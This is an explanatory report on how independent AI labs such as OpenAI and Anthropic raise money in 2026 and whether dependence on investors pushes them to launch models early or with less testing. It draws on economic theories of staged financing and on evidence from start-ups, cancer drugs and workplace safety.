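# Fundraising and release pressure at independent AI labs

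## How do independent AI labs raise money, and what would release pressure mean?

An independent AI lab develops advanced AI models, is not a division of a larger profitable company, and must raise its own capital. Training and running these models takes enormous computing power, and the labs' sales have not covered the cost. Investors have made up the difference by buying new shares, usually every few months to a year and so far at a higher price each time.

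Release pressure is anything that makes a lab launch a model earlier, or with less testing, than it otherwise would. Dependence on investors may be one source. Competition is another, since a lab with all the money it wanted might still hurry to launch before its rivals. Their effects are hard to tell apart because both lead to earlier or less tested launches.

### Which labs are independent

The largest independent labs under this definition are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The definition also covers smaller start-ups such as Mistral AI in France. It excludes Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams because their parent companies' advertising profits pay for their computers.

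The group shrank in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and so stopped raising money on its own. SpaceX has since held an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic followed on 19 November with an IPO that overtook SpaceX's as the largest ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Anthropic is still independent in that no parent company funds it, but it can now sell shares on the open market and no longer has to negotiate each sale in private.

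Of the three big American labs that relied on private money at the start of 2026, only OpenAI still does. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the present "an ill-advised moment to go public", and OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports his remark alongside reports of a new private sale.

### Rounds and valuations

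In a funding round, usually one of a series, a company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares. A "post-money" valuation includes the cash just raised, and a "pre-money" one excludes it. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a round of $122bn at a valuation of $852bn post-money, or $730bn pre-money. Dina used the lower figure from this round as OpenAI's latest valuation, while many other reports use the higher one.

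Investors in a funding round buy a small part of a company, and the valuation is what the whole company would be worth at the same price. The amount raised can also be more than the cash received. OpenAI described its $122bn as "committed capital", and $35bn of the $50bn that Amazon promised depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Investors call such an instalment a tranche.

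A down round is a funding round at a lower valuation than the previous one. Companies dread down rounds partly because earlier investors often have contracts that entitle them to extra shares if a later investor pays less per share, and because employees' options granted at the old price may become worthless.

Since most labs lose money, investors value them on revenue instead of profit. They often use a run rate, which scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a year. OpenAI reported $2bn of revenue a month in March 2026, a run rate of $24bn. When a company's sales are rising, its run rate is always higher than its revenue over the past twelve months, and in this industry the gap can be very wide. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6bn in all of 2025 and $16.2bn in the first half of 2026, according to IPO prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan,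 2026). Companies also have some choice in what they count towards a run rate. In September 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50bn, almost $20bn less than the figure it had given them a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026).

### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). It had planned on $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The offering was for 980 million shares, worth $81.3bn. Existing holders sold 23.6 million of them and kept the proceeds. Anthropic issued the other 956.4 million, raising about $79.4bn before fees.

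At the IPO price of $83, Anthropic was valued at about $1.5tn "fully diluted", which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. That was more than 50% above the $965bn valuation from its last private round in May, though some investors had earlier expected $2tn. Trading opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the shares closed their first day at just over $97. A listed company's valuation changes throughout the trading day, while a private company can go months without a new one, so its next funding round reflects months of change at once.

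### OpenAI's November round

Press accounts of OpenAI's latest round disagree on two points, the original target and the amount now in hand.

In mid-September investors offered to buy in at $1.2tn, while OpenAI thought itself worth at least $1.5tn. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, cited two investors who said OpenAI first sought up to $30bn at a $1.5tn valuation. Bloomberg reported a target of at least $30bn at $1.4tn, according to a summary by the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026), *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元*. The Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, reported $30bn at $1.4tn or more. The $1.4tn figure is better sourced. Most likely, OpenAI initially hoped for $1.5tn and meant to accept no less than $1.4tn when it went to investors.

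OpenAI then cut its target to as much as $20bn at a $1.25tn valuation. It received about $11bn on 6 November, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, expected up to $9bn more within weeks. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduced a social media post that cited CNBC for a total of $15bn by 12 November. But on 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had still secured about $11bn and had given investors more time to commit, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. Faisal's summary needs some care, since it also puts the proceeds of Anthropic's IPO above $100bn, more than the shares on offer could have fetched at $83 each. But its $11bn figure for OpenAI agrees with Reuters and Bloomberg, so that amount is firm.

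OpenAI sold shares for less than it had asked but for much more than it got in March, so the sale was not a down round.

The table lists both companies' main funding rounds since 2023. The last column shows the fraction of the company that the new investors bought, which is the amount raised divided by the valuation. Microsoft's 2023 deal has a dash there because Microsoft bought rights to future profits, not ordinary shares. Other dashes mark figures that the source in that row doesn't give.

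| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Source | Part sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI | $10bn from Microsoft | $29bn | press reports | — |
| May 2023 | Anthropic | $450m | — | company announcement | — |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | $157bn | Fortune | 4.2% |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | company announcement | 5.7% |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40bn | $300bn | company announcement | 13.3% |
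| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $183bn | company announcement | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn | company announcement | 7.9% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn committed | $852bn | OpenAI | 14.3% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | — | $965bn | Inquisitr | — |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11bn of up to $20bn | $1.25tn | Reuters | 0.9% (1.6% if full) |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (IPO) | $79.4bn in new shares at $83 | about $1.5tn | Anthropic, Inquisitr | 5.3% |

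OpenAI's valuation in October 2024 was about double its valuation that February (Mathews, 2024, *IT’S OFFICIAL*, Fortune). It has since grown eightfold. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and its IPO.

### What a lower price costs the owners

When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of it. This is called dilution. A funding round that raises *I* at a post-money valuation of *V* dilutes existing shareholders by *I*/*V*, so an owner with a stake *s* before the round has *s* × (1 − *I*/*V*) after it.

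OpenAI originally planned to raise $30bn. At a valuation of $1.4tn, the existing owners would give up 30/1,400, or 2.1% of the company. At $1.25tn, they would give up 30/1,250, or 2.4%. A holder of 10% would end with 9.79% at the higher valuation and 9.76% at the lower. For all the owners together, the difference is about a quarter of a percentage point, worth some $3.2bn. *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) quotes a Financial Times figure of about $13.5bn for OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter, including pay in shares. At that rate, the extra dilution costs the owners about as much as three weeks of losses.

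If a small lab needs $500m, its owners give up 25% of the company at a valuation of $2bn and 50% at $1bn. Founders who held half the shares would keep 37.5% at the higher valuation and 25% at the lower one, where they may well lose control. If an impressive launch before the round could raise the valuation from $1bn to $2bn, the founders would have a strong reason to bring the launch forward.

Dilution alone therefore puts heavy pressure on small labs and little on the largest. However, a large lab is protected only when the round is small relative to its valuation. OpenAI sold 14.3% of itself in March 2026, and a 10% lower price would have raised that to 15.9%. A lower price also reduces the value of existing shares, by about 11% in the drop from $1.4tn to $1.25tn. That matters most to employees and early investors who hope to sell soon.

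The larger danger for a big lab is failing to raise money at all, and OpenAI is far more exposed to it than Anthropic. The $11bn that OpenAI received in November is less than one quarter's operating loss, although part of that loss is pay in shares, which uses no cash, and the company could also draw on its March commitments. It has promised more than $665bn for chips and data centres, according to a report in The Information that Deutscher cited. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was $567m. It lost $104bn in the first nine months of 2026, but much of that came from a one-off charge, and its IPO raised about 140 times its latest quarterly operating loss. Spending on computing capacity can far exceed operating losses, so this ratio makes Anthropic look more secure than it is, but its need to sell more shares is still less urgent than OpenAI's.

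### The hypothesis in three links

The claim that fundraising causes release pressure is a chain, and it fails if any one link fails.

- The need link: the lab must complete another round, at an acceptable price, to carry on with its plans.
- The reward link: investors pay more, or pay at all, because of visible launches or the growth that launches bring.
- The response link: the lab moves its launch dates or shortens its testing because of what investors reward.

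The need link is the easiest to check, because losses, cash and commitments appear in prospectuses and press reports. It is strong for OpenAI in late 2026 and weaker for Anthropic since the IPO. Need can also vary from month to month within one company, which makes a test possible. If money drives launches, a lab should hurry more when it is short of cash than just after it closes a funding round.

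Evidence that investors reward releases would have to come from what investors say and what they pay for. OpenAI cited its newest models and demand for its coding tool to support its $1.5tn valuation, but that does not show what persuaded investors. They might care more about revenue, which can grow for months without a new model, or about a lab's reputation for careful work, in which case the need to raise money could delay a release.

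The response link is the hardest to establish because it concerns what a lab would have done otherwise. Dates alone cannot settle it. Anthropic announced its May 2026 funding round and released Claude Opus 4.8 on the same day. The round could have hastened the release, or the model could have been ready anyway and the company picked a good day for both announcements. Stronger evidence would be a document or witness showing that managers moved a release date or cut a test with a funding round in mind.

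Competition could lead to the same hurried launch with no investor involved. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because Google faces the same rivals as the independent labs but does not need to sell shares to pay for its next model. If Google cuts its testing as short as the independent labs do, competition explains most of the hurry. Fundraising is the better explanation if the independent labs hurry more than Google, and mainly when they are short of money.

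## Why might staged funding push a company to launch early?

Investors rarely start by giving a young company all the money it will need. They fund a year or two of work, look at the results, and then decide whether to fund more. Economists call this staged financing. An independent AI lab's funding rounds are a loose form of it, even when each round has different investors, because the lab has to keep showing progress to people who can decline to invest.

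### Why investors pay in stages

Venture capital firms invest other people's money in risky young companies at fairly well-defined stages, as Sahlman described in *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (1990). Each payment is only large enough to take the company to its next milestone. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing*, which draws on the history of the Silicon Valley start-up GO Corporation, explains staged funding as a remedy for shirking.

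Paying in stages also lets an investor stop funding a project before spending much on it. Suppose a project needs $10m now and $90m later, and the first stage has a one-in-five chance of showing that the idea works. An investor who pays in stages spends the $90m only if the first stage succeeds, so they spend $28m on average, compared with $100m if they pay everything at the start.

The option to stop funding a company is most valuable when outsiders find the company hard to judge. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with heavy research spending and few tangible assets. An investor can sell a failed company's buildings but not its half-finished research. AI labs spend heavily on research, so by this reasoning their investors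 should want frequent checks.

Many investors write their conditions into the contract. *Convertibles and Milestones in Staged Financing* (Wang and Wang, 2007) cites a finding by Kaplan and Strömberg that about 73% of venture fundings included at least one explicit condition. Amazon's conditional funding promise to OpenAI is a very large example.

### How the option to stop distorts early results

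A company's founder and its investor have different interests. If the investor stops paying, the founder loses the company and may get little in return, whereas further payments preserve the founder's chance of success at the investor's expense. So even a founder who privately doubts the project will usually want the next payment.

Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, turned this conflict into a model. In outline, it runs as follows:

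1. The investor pays the first instalment.
2. The founder works on the project and can also take steps that make the early results look better than they are.
3. The investor sees the early results, but not how much the founder has improved their appearance.
4. The investor either abandons the project or pays the next instalment.
5. If the project continues, its real worth comes out later, and the two sides divide the proceeds.

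Window dressing means making short-term results look better, in a way that harms later results, so that investors keep paying. In this model, the founder benefits from it because it makes the investor less likely to stop at step 4. *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the founder always does it when the investor holds a plain mixture of debt and shares.

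A convertible security with well-chosen terms can remove a founder's temptation to inflate early results. It starts as a loan, which the investor may later swap for shares on terms both sides agreed at the start. The investor will want to swap only if the company looks valuable, and the swap leaves the founder with a much smaller stake. Inflating the results therefore makes the founder less likely to lose the project but more likely to lose a large share of its profits.

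Convertibles accounted for 93% of venture investments in 2005, according to industry data that Wang and Wang reproduce. But they discourage window dressing only because the investor and founder fix the terms before the results come in. When an AI lab sells new shares to new investors, the two sides agree on the price after the results come in. Good early results then bring the owners both the money and less dilution, so nothing offsets the temptation to window-dress.

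### When the founder needs a great deal of money

Even a traditional convertible security may not be enough. *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement* (Laux, 2026) adds a founder who chooses how hard to work and has less reason to work if good results will lead the investor to take more of the company. A better remedy is to promise the founder a payment if the investors stop the project, so that bad news does the founder less harm.

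In Laux's model a bad project has a probability *m* of producing a good early result, and the founder chooses *m* by deciding how much to manipulate:

*m* = (1 − *a*)(*B* − *Y*)/*k*

Here *a* is the chance that the project is good, *B* is the personal value to the founder of continuing, *Y* is the payment if the investors stop, and *k* measures how costly manipulation is. If *Y* equals *B*, the founder doesn't mind stopping and *m* is zero. Laux illustrates the model with a version in which investors replace the founder instead of closing the project. In that version, with *a* = 0.6, *B* = 2, *Y* = 1.39 and *k* = 1.6, a weak founder has about a 15% chance of passing for a strong one.

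The founder in that illustration would like to offer investors a contract with *Y* = 2, because investors pay more when they can trust the results. But a payment to a departing founder comes out of the money that investors need to get back, so a founder who has to raise a lot of outside money can't afford to offer that contract. Laux therefore expects more manipulation when the company needs more capital, especially when the next instalment is larger. Investors would then continue funding more bad projects, even though they have more at stake in the decision.

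Laux expects the opposite among internet start-ups after 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power and new companies no longer had to buy their own servers. The big AI labs have instead raised ever larger rounds. Laux also names AI as a field where outsiders struggle to interpret results, since a good score on a selected benchmark may be weak evidence of commercial prospects. In the formula, this difficulty means a lower *k* and more manipulation. These predictions come from a model of a founder with one project, which describes a small start-up better than it describes OpenAI.

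An early launch also differs from the manipulation that Laux describes, which makes a company look better without changing it, because a launch gives customers a real product. But a lab that launches before it finishes testing gains users, revenue and publicity before the funding round and discovers many of the product's faults afterwards.

### Why it continues when investors know about it

Experienced investors know that companies do this. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed why the practice persists even when investors allow for it.

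In Stein's model managers can raise this year's earnings by *b*, but doing so cuts next year's earnings by *c*(*b*), which is more than a fair rate of interest would justify. They might save money on customer service, for instance, and lose customers later. Investors see the earnings but not the borrowing. They use current earnings to forecast future ones, and the forecast sets the share price. Managers care about today's price because they expect to sell a fraction π of their shares at that price. They borrow until

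*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/*r*]

The left side is what the last dollar borrowed will cost next year. On the right, *r* is the yearly return that investors require, and α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that they give to current earnings in their forecast. If π is zero, the last dollar costs 1 + *r*, which is the fair price, and managers don't borrow. In an invented example where *r* and π are both 10% and α is 0.5, managers will give up as much as $1.83 next year for one more dollar today, when the fair price would be $1.10.

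Investors in the model work out how much managers will borrow from future earnings and subtract it, so the share price is right. Managers would be better off if they all stopped borrowing. But investors can't see whether a particular manager has stopped, so they keep subtracting the usual amount, and the earnings of a manager who stops look worse than they are. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

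An AI lab could face the same problem. If investors assume every lab cuts testing short, they will discount every launch a little. A lab that spends two more months on tests will then look two months behind.

Three features of the model bear on how strong this pressure would be.

Sacrificing future results to look better now works only if investors can't see the sacrifice. Stein points out that outsiders can easily see spending on a new factory, so managers gain little by cutting it. Investors can see a launch date much more easily than they can see which tests a lab skipped, so testing is likely to be cut.

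Stein treats a company with little cash as one with a high π, because it will have to raise outside money by issuing new shares. The pressure starts well before the sale, as soon as managers know it is coming. A lab that always has another funding round ahead might therefore hurry every launch, and its launches would not necessarily cluster just before its rounds.

Finally, α is low for many start-ups. A biotechnology company's future depends on drugs it has not yet developed, so investors can learn very little from its current earnings. Stein therefore expected such companies to face less pressure. In the invented example, lowering α to 0.05 cuts the $1.83 to $1.28. AI labs may not have this protection, because investors who value them on a run rate are in effect using a high α.

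A rich parent company lowers π by supplying cash from its other businesses. But Stein warned that the parent's shareholders watch its earnings, and that managers may take money from a research unit to raise those earnings. Google DeepMind therefore still faces some pressure from investors, but that pressure would more likely lead to cuts in research spending than to early launches.

Stein was arguing against the economist Michael Jensen, who thought that pressure from capital markets helped by stopping managers from wasting money. Jensen's view partly applies to AI labs too, because researchers can spend too long polishing a model, and some of the launches that investors speed up may be overdue.

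### Launches as signals

In Stein's model, managers know no more than investors about the company's long-term value. A lab often knows more, because it has used its next AI model and investors haven't. It then needs a signal, a visible action that outsiders can use to judge a quality they can't observe directly.

Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* gives the standard account of signaling. Employers can't observe ability directly, but able people find it easier to get a degree. If a degree is hard enough for everyone else that only able people get one, employers can use it to identify them, even if it teaches nothing useful. A signal works only when it is easier for good candidates to send than for bad ones.

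A public launch can help investors tell strong labs from weak ones, because a lab with a poor model risks far more embarrassment by letting millions of people use it than a lab with a reliable one. But if a weak lab will close anyway unless it raises money, a bad launch leaves it little worse off. It will then launch alongside the strong labs, and investors will learn little from the launch. A lab can also show its model to investors privately, which provides less evidence of demand but doesn't expose the public to an untested product.

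### The danger that money dries up

A company can do well and still fail to raise money because investors have stopped funding companies in general. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) calls this financing risk, the risk that later investors will refuse to fund a company even though its value with full funding has not changed. Venture investment fell steeply in 2001 and again in 2008.

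In one model of staged funding, a company has to clear a hurdle, such as a technical problem, and each attempt costs the same amount. An attempt may fail outright, lead to the company's sale, or be inconclusive, in which case the company needs money to try again. An investor who pays for one attempt must guess whether someone else will pay for the next. If every investor expects the others to refuse, they all refuse, and the company closes even without bad news about its product.

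In one example, a company needs $1 for a 50% chance of earning $4. If it earns nothing, another $1 buys a second 50% chance. The company is worth $1.50 at the start, after subtracting its expected costs. If nobody will pay the second dollar, it is worth only $1, so a third of its value depends on later investors' willingness to fund it.

Investors can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but they then lose the option to stop funding it, which is worth most when the outcome is most uncertain. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that financing risk does the most damage to highly innovative companies that investors can't afford to fund all at once. The large AI labs fit this description well.

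Financing risk could lead a lab to launch earlier or later. A lab that expects funding to become scarce has a reason to launch quickly and raise money while it can. But it also has a reason to delay and save cash, because serving a new model to millions of people uses a lot of computing power. Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, similarly suggests that worried start-ups might either cut costs and delay investment or take bigger risks to impress investors. Chen's model predicts caution, and data on American start-ups are consistent with that prediction, which counts against the idea that fear about money generally speeds companies up.

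### An example with invented figures

All the figures here are invented. A lab is about to seek a funding round, and its owners will lose $5bn if the round fails. The lab can launch a new model now or wait until it has finished testing.

Launching now would raise the chance of closing the round from 60% to 80%. The owners would lose $5bn if the round failed, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth $1bn to them. Waiting for the tests would save the lab an expected $0.4bn in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. Launching now leaves the owners $0.6bn better off, so the lab launches without waiting for the tests.

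In general, the lab launches early if

Δ*p* × *L* > *h*

where Δ*p* is the increase in the chance of closing the round, *L* is what the owners lose if it fails, and *h* is the expected loss to the lab from skipping the tests. With these values of *L* and *h*, the lab launches early whenever that raises the chance of closing by more than 8 points.

If the lab instead has enough cash for two years, a launch today raises the chance of closing the next round by only 2 points, because the round is so far off. That increase is worth $0.1bn, less than the $0.4bn that testing would save, so the lab waits. The model, the tests and the owners' attitude to risk are the same as before.

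A lab can gain some of this time by borrowing. In *The Leveraging of Silicon Valley*, Davis, Morse and Wang (2018) found that start-ups use loans in 28–40% of venture financings. They argued that a loan can reduce dilution by making the cash last longer, though it also makes the company more likely to fail.

Having plenty of cash makes a lab careful only about losses it expects to bear. The example so far assumes that the lab pays for all the harm. Suppose instead that $0.35bn of the $0.4bn falls on outsiders, such as people whom criminals use the model to defraud. The owners then weigh their gain against a loss of only $0.05bn. Even the lab with two years of cash launches early, for a gain of $0.1bn, although the total harm is still $0.4bn.

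Competition can also lead a lab to launch early. Suppose the lab with two years of cash, which bears the full $0.4bn, would also lose $0.5bn in sales to a rival if it waited. Launching early would then be worth $0.6bn, of which only $0.1bn comes from fundraising. That is more than the $0.4bn it bears, so the lab launches.

The example also assumes that a launch always helps close the round, but an untested model might fail in public before the investors sign. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 30%, and it would cut the chance of closing to 20%. For the lab that is short of cash, the overall chance of closing after an early launch is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%. That is only 2 points better than waiting, and the lab waits because it needs the money.

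### Theories that point the other way

Staged financing may not cause more manipulation than raising all the money at once, since a founder who does the latter still has to impress investors once. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) compares the two and concludes that total manipulation over two short-term rounds can be higher or lower than under long-term funding. One possible reason it could be lower is that a founder whose funding all depends on a single decision has a lot to gain from distorting it, whereas staging divides the funding across several decisions.

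*Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing* (Yung, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that manipulation tends to persist, because a company's behavior in early rounds affects its behavior later. If so, a lab's habits when it was small could matter more than how badly it needs its latest round. The 2015 paper likewise finds that rules against fraud do more good when they target the first round.

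A little manipulation of financial reports might help investors. If a company with excellent long-term prospects has one bad quarter, a flattering report would give a truer picture than an honest one, which would make the company look weak. Paul Povel and a co-author argue that this is possible, according to *Determining Selective Manipulation* from the C. T. Bauer College of Business. Similarly, a lab with a very strong model due next year might release a modest one now so that investors don't wrongly conclude it has stalled. This helps investors only if most of the labs that do it have good prospects.

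Investors can also choose to be patient. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) showed that the best way to encourage innovation is to tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for long-term success. In a laboratory experiment in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, people on such terms explored more. Tian and Wang (2014) studied tolerance for failure among venture capital firms. An AI lab with patient investors would have much less to fear from a late launch.

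An investor who promises to keep funding a company, though, gives up the option to stop. Myers and co-authors (2005) suggest a compromise in which a group of investors commits in advance to financing the later stages. In their model, the founder works harder and the investors can still abandon a bad project. Founders would still have some reason to make a bad project look good.

Investors might also learn to ignore launches that a lab has obviously timed to impress them. This would weaken the pressure to launch early if they could tell a hurried launch from a careful one. If they can't, they will discount both, and Stein's trap remains. Letting investors inspect a lab's test records before paying would do more to remove the pressure, because the lab could no longer gain by hiding which tests it had skipped.

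## What happened in other industries when funding depended on visible progress?

In theory, a company that needs its investors' next payment may rush its product and cut corners. No study seems to test that whole claim, but economists have tested parts of it on start-ups, drug companies and ordinary employers.

### Do venture-backed companies launch sooner?

In *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, Hellmann and Puri (2000) used hand-collected data to compare high-tech start-ups in Silicon Valley with and without venture capital. Those with venture capital brought a product to market significantly sooner. The difference was greatest among innovators, meaning companies trying to create something new rather than imitate a rival.

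Investors may have hurried these companies, but money also pays for more engineers, who can finish sooner without skipping tests. A company that launches a year early may have cut its testing or just avoided a year of indecision, and we can't tell which from the launch date.

Investors may also pick companies that would have been fast anyway. Hellmann and Puri did find that innovators were more likely than imitators to get venture capital. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend studied new airline routes that shortened investors' journeys to companies they had already funded, which let them separate investors' influence from their choice of companies. The new routes led to more innovation and a better chance of a successful exit, in which investors sell their stake at a profit. Investors therefore do change the companies they fund, though the study did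 not measure speed or safety.

Hsu (2000), in *Do Venture Capitalists Affect Commercialization Strategies at Start-ups?*, compared 118 technical projects. Venture capital was the main source of money for 55, and the other 63 relied mainly on research grants from a US government program for small businesses. The program takes no shares and leaves the company to manage its own project. The venture-backed projects took an average of 35.6 months from idea to first sale, compared with 52.8 months for the grant-funded ones.

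These are raw averages from a paper that was mainly about whether start-ups license their technology or compete on their own. The times varied so much that a few very slow projects could explain much of the 17-month gap. The venture-backed projects had also received about $17m each, compared with less than $3m for the others, although Hsu warns that these amounts are unreliable. Every company in the sample had a product on sale, so the sample leaves out any that rushed and failed.

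The grants also came in stages. A company could get up to $100,000 to prove its idea, and only then apply for up to $750,000 more. Both groups had to show progress to get more money, so the comparison provides little evidence about staged financing itself. It is closer to a test of what happens when funders own shares and sit on the board.

### Cancer drugs

New drugs go through three main phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small number of people, Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work, and Phase III tests whether it works in a larger group. Starting the next phase is visible progress, so a company that wants to impress investors has a reason to continue after weak results.

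Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs from publicly traded companies that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with early-stage ones that had not yet developed a drug. The early-stage companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their drugs had much less promising Phase II results and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The early-stage companies seem to have continued with drugs that an established company would have dropped.

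This pattern was stronger in the early-stage companies with large cash reserves, so a shortage of money was probably not the cause. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers at early-stage companies were reluctant to give up their only viable drug, whereas managers at established companies had others to work on.

This fits the founder in the theory who always wants to continue, but these managers need not have been desperate for the next payment. The result doesn't rule out pressure from fundraising, because a company with little cash may want to impress investors with a Phase II trial but be unable to afford one.

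The two groups of drugs may also have differed from the start. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which analyzes more than 3,000 American drug projects from 1980 to 1994, stresses that companies choose which compounds to test in people based partly on scientific promise and partly on expected profit. If established companies discarded more weak compounds before Phase I, their drugs would have done better later regardless of how willing their managers were to stop projects.

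If Guedj and Scharfstein are right, a large funding round would not necessarily make an AI lab more careful. A lab that depends on one family of models might use the money to keep developing a disappointing model, while Google could more easily abandon one because it has other products.

### Injuries at work

Public companies are regularly judged on visible progress, because financial analysts publish forecasts of their profits. Missing a forecast even slightly can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's fell 22% when its profit for one quarter of 2004 was a penny per share below the forecast, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

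Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether companies meet earnings forecasts at their workers' expense. An article by the two economists, reposted by Metroforensics (2017), describes a sample of 35,350 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 had an injury or illness at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. The difference was about 12%, or between 5% and 15% after allowing for other factors.

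Injuries were more common where these companies had cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees had produced more. The spending cuts and the higher output both resemble ways of making a company's results look better than they are.

Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts didn't have high injury rates, as they should have if busy years, rather than pressure from investors, had raised injuries along with profits. The comparison may even understate the effect of that pressure, because it counts companies that cut corners and still missed their forecasts as unpressured. But managers who regularly land just above a forecast may be people who would cut corners without pressure.

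Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked at shortage of money more directly. They had 43,721 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. Their main calculation took this form:

injuries per 1,000 hours = *w* + *i* + *s* + *β* × (debt ÷ assets) + other factors

Here *w* is the workplace's own usual injury rate, *i* is the effect of that year on its industry, and *s* is the effect of that year on its state. The estimate of *β* was 0.0063. A typical large difference in debt (one standard deviation) is 0.219 of a company's assets, which corresponds to 0.0014 more injuries per 1,000 hours the following year. That is an increase of 5.6% over the average of 0.0247, or roughly one extra injury a year for every 430 workers.

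The *i* term removes anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, including tougher competition, so the result helps separate the effects of money from those of competition. Injuries had no relation to a company's later debt, so accidents probably didn't cause the borrowing. Still, Cohn and Wardlaw don't treat this calculation as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries overall, but that link disappeared once the calculation allowed for each workplace's usual injury rate.

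For better evidence, they used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a new law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- Lenders pulled back from August 2007, which hurt companies that had a lot of debt to repay in 2008.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, so oil companies had more to spend on their other businesses.

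For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces at affected companies with similar ones elsewhere. Injury rates broadly fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with more debt. A large increase in cash flow (again one standard deviation) was associated with 8% to 12% fewer injuries. The oil test is weak alone because it covers only 19 affected companies. But the three events mostly affected different companies, and another explanation would have to fit all three.

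Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that companies cut safety spending because it pays off slowly and serious accidents are rare, which makes its benefits hard to demonstrate to investors. The same is true of testing an AI model for rare but serious failures.

These results are consistent with the cancer study, because extra cash can pay both for safety and for continuing a project that should be stopped. An AI lab that has just raised money might therefore test its models more thoroughly and still be too slow to abandon a bad one.

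Other research also mostly links financial strain to worse safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that when a company breaks a condition of a loan, which gives the lender more influence over it, the lender's pressure to cut costs makes the workplace less safe. An investor who can withhold a tranche has similar influence over an AI lab. Cohn and Wardlaw cite two studies in which airlines with lower profit margins had more serious accidents. But they also cite Filer and Golbe (2003), who found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. That sample was small, though, and a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule that inspectors check.

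Attention from investors can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. The link is stronger where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers at the more widely followed companies were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Analysts can therefore discourage managers from neglecting safety, even though the profit forecasts they produce can add pressure to neglect it.

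### Product recalls

No study appears to have compared recalls or injuries from the products of venture-backed companies with those of similar companies that had no venture capital, which would be the most direct evidence. *Beneficial, Harmful, or Both?* (Bendig, Hensellek and Schulte, 2023) connects venture capital with recalls at the large companies that invest in start-ups, not at the start-ups themselves. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2014), whom Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall a product. Venture capital may improve discipline in some respects. *Does Venture Capital Backing Improve Disclosure Controls and Procedures?* (Cumming, Hass and colleagues, 2022) found that newly listed companies with venture backing had fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls, but the finding concerns financial disclosure, not product safety.

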